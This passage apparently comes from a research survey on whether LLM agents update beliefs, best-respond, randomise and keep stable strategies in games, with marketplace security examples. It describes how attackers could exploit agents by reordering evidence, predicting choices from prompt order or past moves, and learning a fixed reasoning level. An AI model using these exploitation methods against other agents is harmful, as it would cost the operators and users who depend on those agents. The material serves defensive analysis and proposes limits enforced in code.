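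A sender may also gain by reordering evidence, even without changing it. Bayes' rule gives the same final answer regardless of the order in which independent pieces of evidence arrive. But in courtroom games, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Models departed from Bayes' rule even when the prompt told them to follow it.

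A defender can't correct these errors with a fixed adjustment, because their direction varies. Sobotka and colleagues found updates that were too small, but *BayesBench* (2026) reports that larger models can update too much after a series of coin flips. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found over-reaction when reasoning models chose a series of experiments. A principal can check for some of these errors without knowing the right answers. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the fact that a Bayesian can't predict which way its own beliefs will move. If an agent that starts favourable to a seller reliably becomes more favourable whatever evidence it reads, it isn't updating correctly.

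### Best responses

Researchers measure how well an agent responds to others by calculating its regret, which is how much more the best available action would have earned. They can also measure its exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by learning the agent's strategy and responding to it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy with zero exploitability is an equilibrium strategy.

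In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new card games with betting, so that models couldn't rely on remembered solutions. They computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games and had ten models play against an equilibrium opponent. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had zero regret on 99.1% of its decisions.

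These results don't rule out that an opponent could exploit the models. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against an equilibrium opponent and has zero regret, but loses every round to anyone who notices. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore estimated that a best-responding opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the strongest models. This estimate may be too low because it assumes that the model's other moves follow the equilibrium, while an opponent could exploit several departures at once.

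The same study shows how well models exploit others. Language models wrote complete strategies as programs, and other models then played against those programs. On five games, the researchers scored each player from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. Three frontier models that could read the opponent's strategy scored between 0.98 and 1.02, where scores above 1 are due to chance. When the strategy was hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. In small games, a general-purpose model that can read its opponent's strategy can therefore respond about as well as the attacker in a Stackelberg analysis.

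Other experiments give less favourable results for older models. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the beliefs they read from each model's activations. That response would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B got only about a third of the way from random play to optimal play, mainly because it made poor use of information it already represented.

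A more capable model can instead solve the wrong game. Zhu and colleagues found that in 145 of its 1,650 written bidding plans, Claude Sonnet 5 formally derived the equilibrium for a different type of auction, one where winners pay their own bids. With three bidders and evenly spread values, that equilibrium is to bid two-thirds of one's value. In a second-price auction, an agent that values an item at $45 would then bid $30 and lose to a rival who bids $35, when bidding $45 would have won the item for $35, a gain of $10. None of GPT-5's plans contained such a derivation.

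Performance also depends on the size of the game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), frontier models played the simple game Nim perfectly but won none of their Connect Four games against a search program. Each model played only ten games of Connect Four, but they lost quickly. Marketplaces are more complicated than Connect Four, so near-perfect play in solvable card games is weak evidence about how agents behave in marketplaces.

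Agents might still reach equilibrium by learning from experience. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that they eventually do, if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their responses to those beliefs become nearly optimal. But the theorem concerns games repeated forever, so it doesn't apply when a thief needs the buyer to make only one purchase. And Sobotka and colleagues found that updating can get worse as a game goes on.

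### Randomising

The shop's agent in the earlier security game needed to check the headphone seller slightly more than two-thirds of the time and the charger seller otherwise. To do this, the agent must work out the right odds and then act on them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tests the two steps separately on three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

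One version of Foster's game has the following payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

At equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, because Column then earns the same on average from either choice. Row's $80 prize affects only Column's equilibrium odds. But when language models reasoned about the game as Row, without a random number tool, they chose Top 95% to 99.7% of the time. People in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time. If Row plays Top 97% of the time, Column can earn an average of $19.70 by always playing Right, compared with $15 at equilibrium.

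Averages can hide this predictability. When Foster reduced Row's largest prize so that neither action looked better, all six models chose whichever action the prompt listed first at least 96% of the time. Because he listed each action first equally often, the totals came close to an even split. An auditor who looked only at those totals would think the models randomised well, even though an attacker who knew the order could predict almost every choice.

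Models also failed when Foster gave them the odds. With reasoning but no tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely action, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. If the shop's agent did the same, it would always check the headphone seller, and the shop would lose $120 instead of about $80.

Showing the models their past choices didn't solve the problem. When told to choose each action half the time, five of the six came close to even totals by switching actions in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so anyone who knew the last choice could usually guess the next.

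With a tool that returned random numbers, the models' average error fell to between 0.9 and 3 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size. But in the game, the models could decide whether to use the tool, and Gemma 4 31B used it in only 7% of decisions when Row's prize was larger. Even with the tool available, an opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium against four of the six models. Foster found no clear gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

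The replies suggest that the models often understand the theory. In every reply from Gemma 4 31B that Foster read, the model computed the equilibrium and then gave reasons for choosing a single action, in one case "since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) had reported the same gap between computing a mixed strategy and playing it. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences may be partly responsible, because *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models were more random before this training.

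### A strategy that stays fixed

Within one version of a model, strategies seem stable enough for an attacker to learn. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason about others. A level-1 player responds to someone who doesn't think strategically, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on. Larger models reasoned at higher levels, but each agent kept the same level throughout a repeated game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) warns that an agent can exploit another that reasons less deeply. An opponent that discovers an agent's level early can keep exploiting that knowledge.

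Behaviour can change in either direction between versions. In an older test, *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) had models choose how much a firm should produce against a rival that always played the equilibrium. GPT-4 came closer to equilibrium than its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, though the test included very few runs. In Buchanan and Foster's study, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.797 for treating two identical portfolios alike, and Gemma 4 31B scored zero. These two models differ in size as well as age, but an operator who upgrades often changes both. In *GENSTRAT*, Claude Fable 5.1, tested in September 2026, had the same overall score as Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested in the spring.

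A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Filbry and colleagues found that turning on reasoning made the same models far better at updating, and Foster changed their odds by adding one paragraph about a random number tool. An operator who reduces reasoning to save money may therefore invalidate a test result without changing the model.

A measured limit applies only to the system tested, so the results from the 3,000 trial messages in the earlier bidding example would no longer apply after an update. Repeating a small part of the test isn't enough to detect rare failures. Even an operator that knows the old version made bad purchases 5% of the time needs about 400 new trials for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

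The operator could keep using the old version, if the provider allows it. The test results would then remain valid, but attackers would have longer to search for weaknesses. Updating may disable an attack tuned to the old version, though the attacker can start testing the new one on the day of its release. An operator that updates should therefore finish its own tests before letting the new version spend money.

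### More rational, but not always safer

Stronger models come closer to the rational benchmark in choosing moves in small games, and with reasoning and code they can update their beliefs almost exactly. They don't come closer in randomising. Reasoning increased Qwen3.8's average error in matching the stated odds from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points, and Shadarevian and colleagues found that the strongest model in their games almost always gave the same answer to the same position.

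Whether this makes an agent safer depends on the task. A headphone agent that always buys the cheapest suitable pair is easy to predict, but the user benefits when sellers undercut one another, as long as the sellers' information is true. But the shop's agent loses money if the thief can predict which seller it will check, even if it otherwise reasons well.

Stronger models also improve the attackers. A defender who assumes that attackers make mistakes could be right about today's attackers and wrong about next year's. A worst-case analysis doesn't need that assumption, and a defender can often replace the other assumptions with limits in ordinary code:

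| Assumption | Methods that need it | What the tests show | What can still be proved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Predictions from payoffs; choice models that put a price on a badge | Models avoid plainly worse options and rarely form cycles, but irrelevant options change their relative odds | With a $200 cap in code, no single purchase costs more than $200. If code removes plainly worse listings first, they can't act as decoys |
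| Coherent beliefs | Bayesian limits on persuasion | Nearly exact with reasoning when the prompt states the odds; poor without reasoning, and sensitive to the order of evidence | Text can't change a value that code computes without using that text, such as the delivery address |
| Best responses | Nash and Stackelberg predictions | Nearly perfect for frontier models in small solved games; some plans solve the wrong auction, and larger games remain difficult | If code checks the headphone seller two-thirds of the time, a thief posing as one seller costs the shop at most about $83 on average, whether or not the thief is rational |
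| Ability to randomise | Mixed strategies, including random checks | Without a tool, models usually choose the likelier action. With one, they follow stated odds closely, but some don't use it in games | The $83 limit holds if code makes the draw in secret and enforces the result |
| A strategy that stays fixed | Learning attacks; measured rates of error, obedience and persuasion | Stable within a repeated game, but versions, settings and tools can change it | With a 1% slippage limit in code, control over messages and order adds at most $91 to what others can extract from the example swap, whichever model the agent uses |
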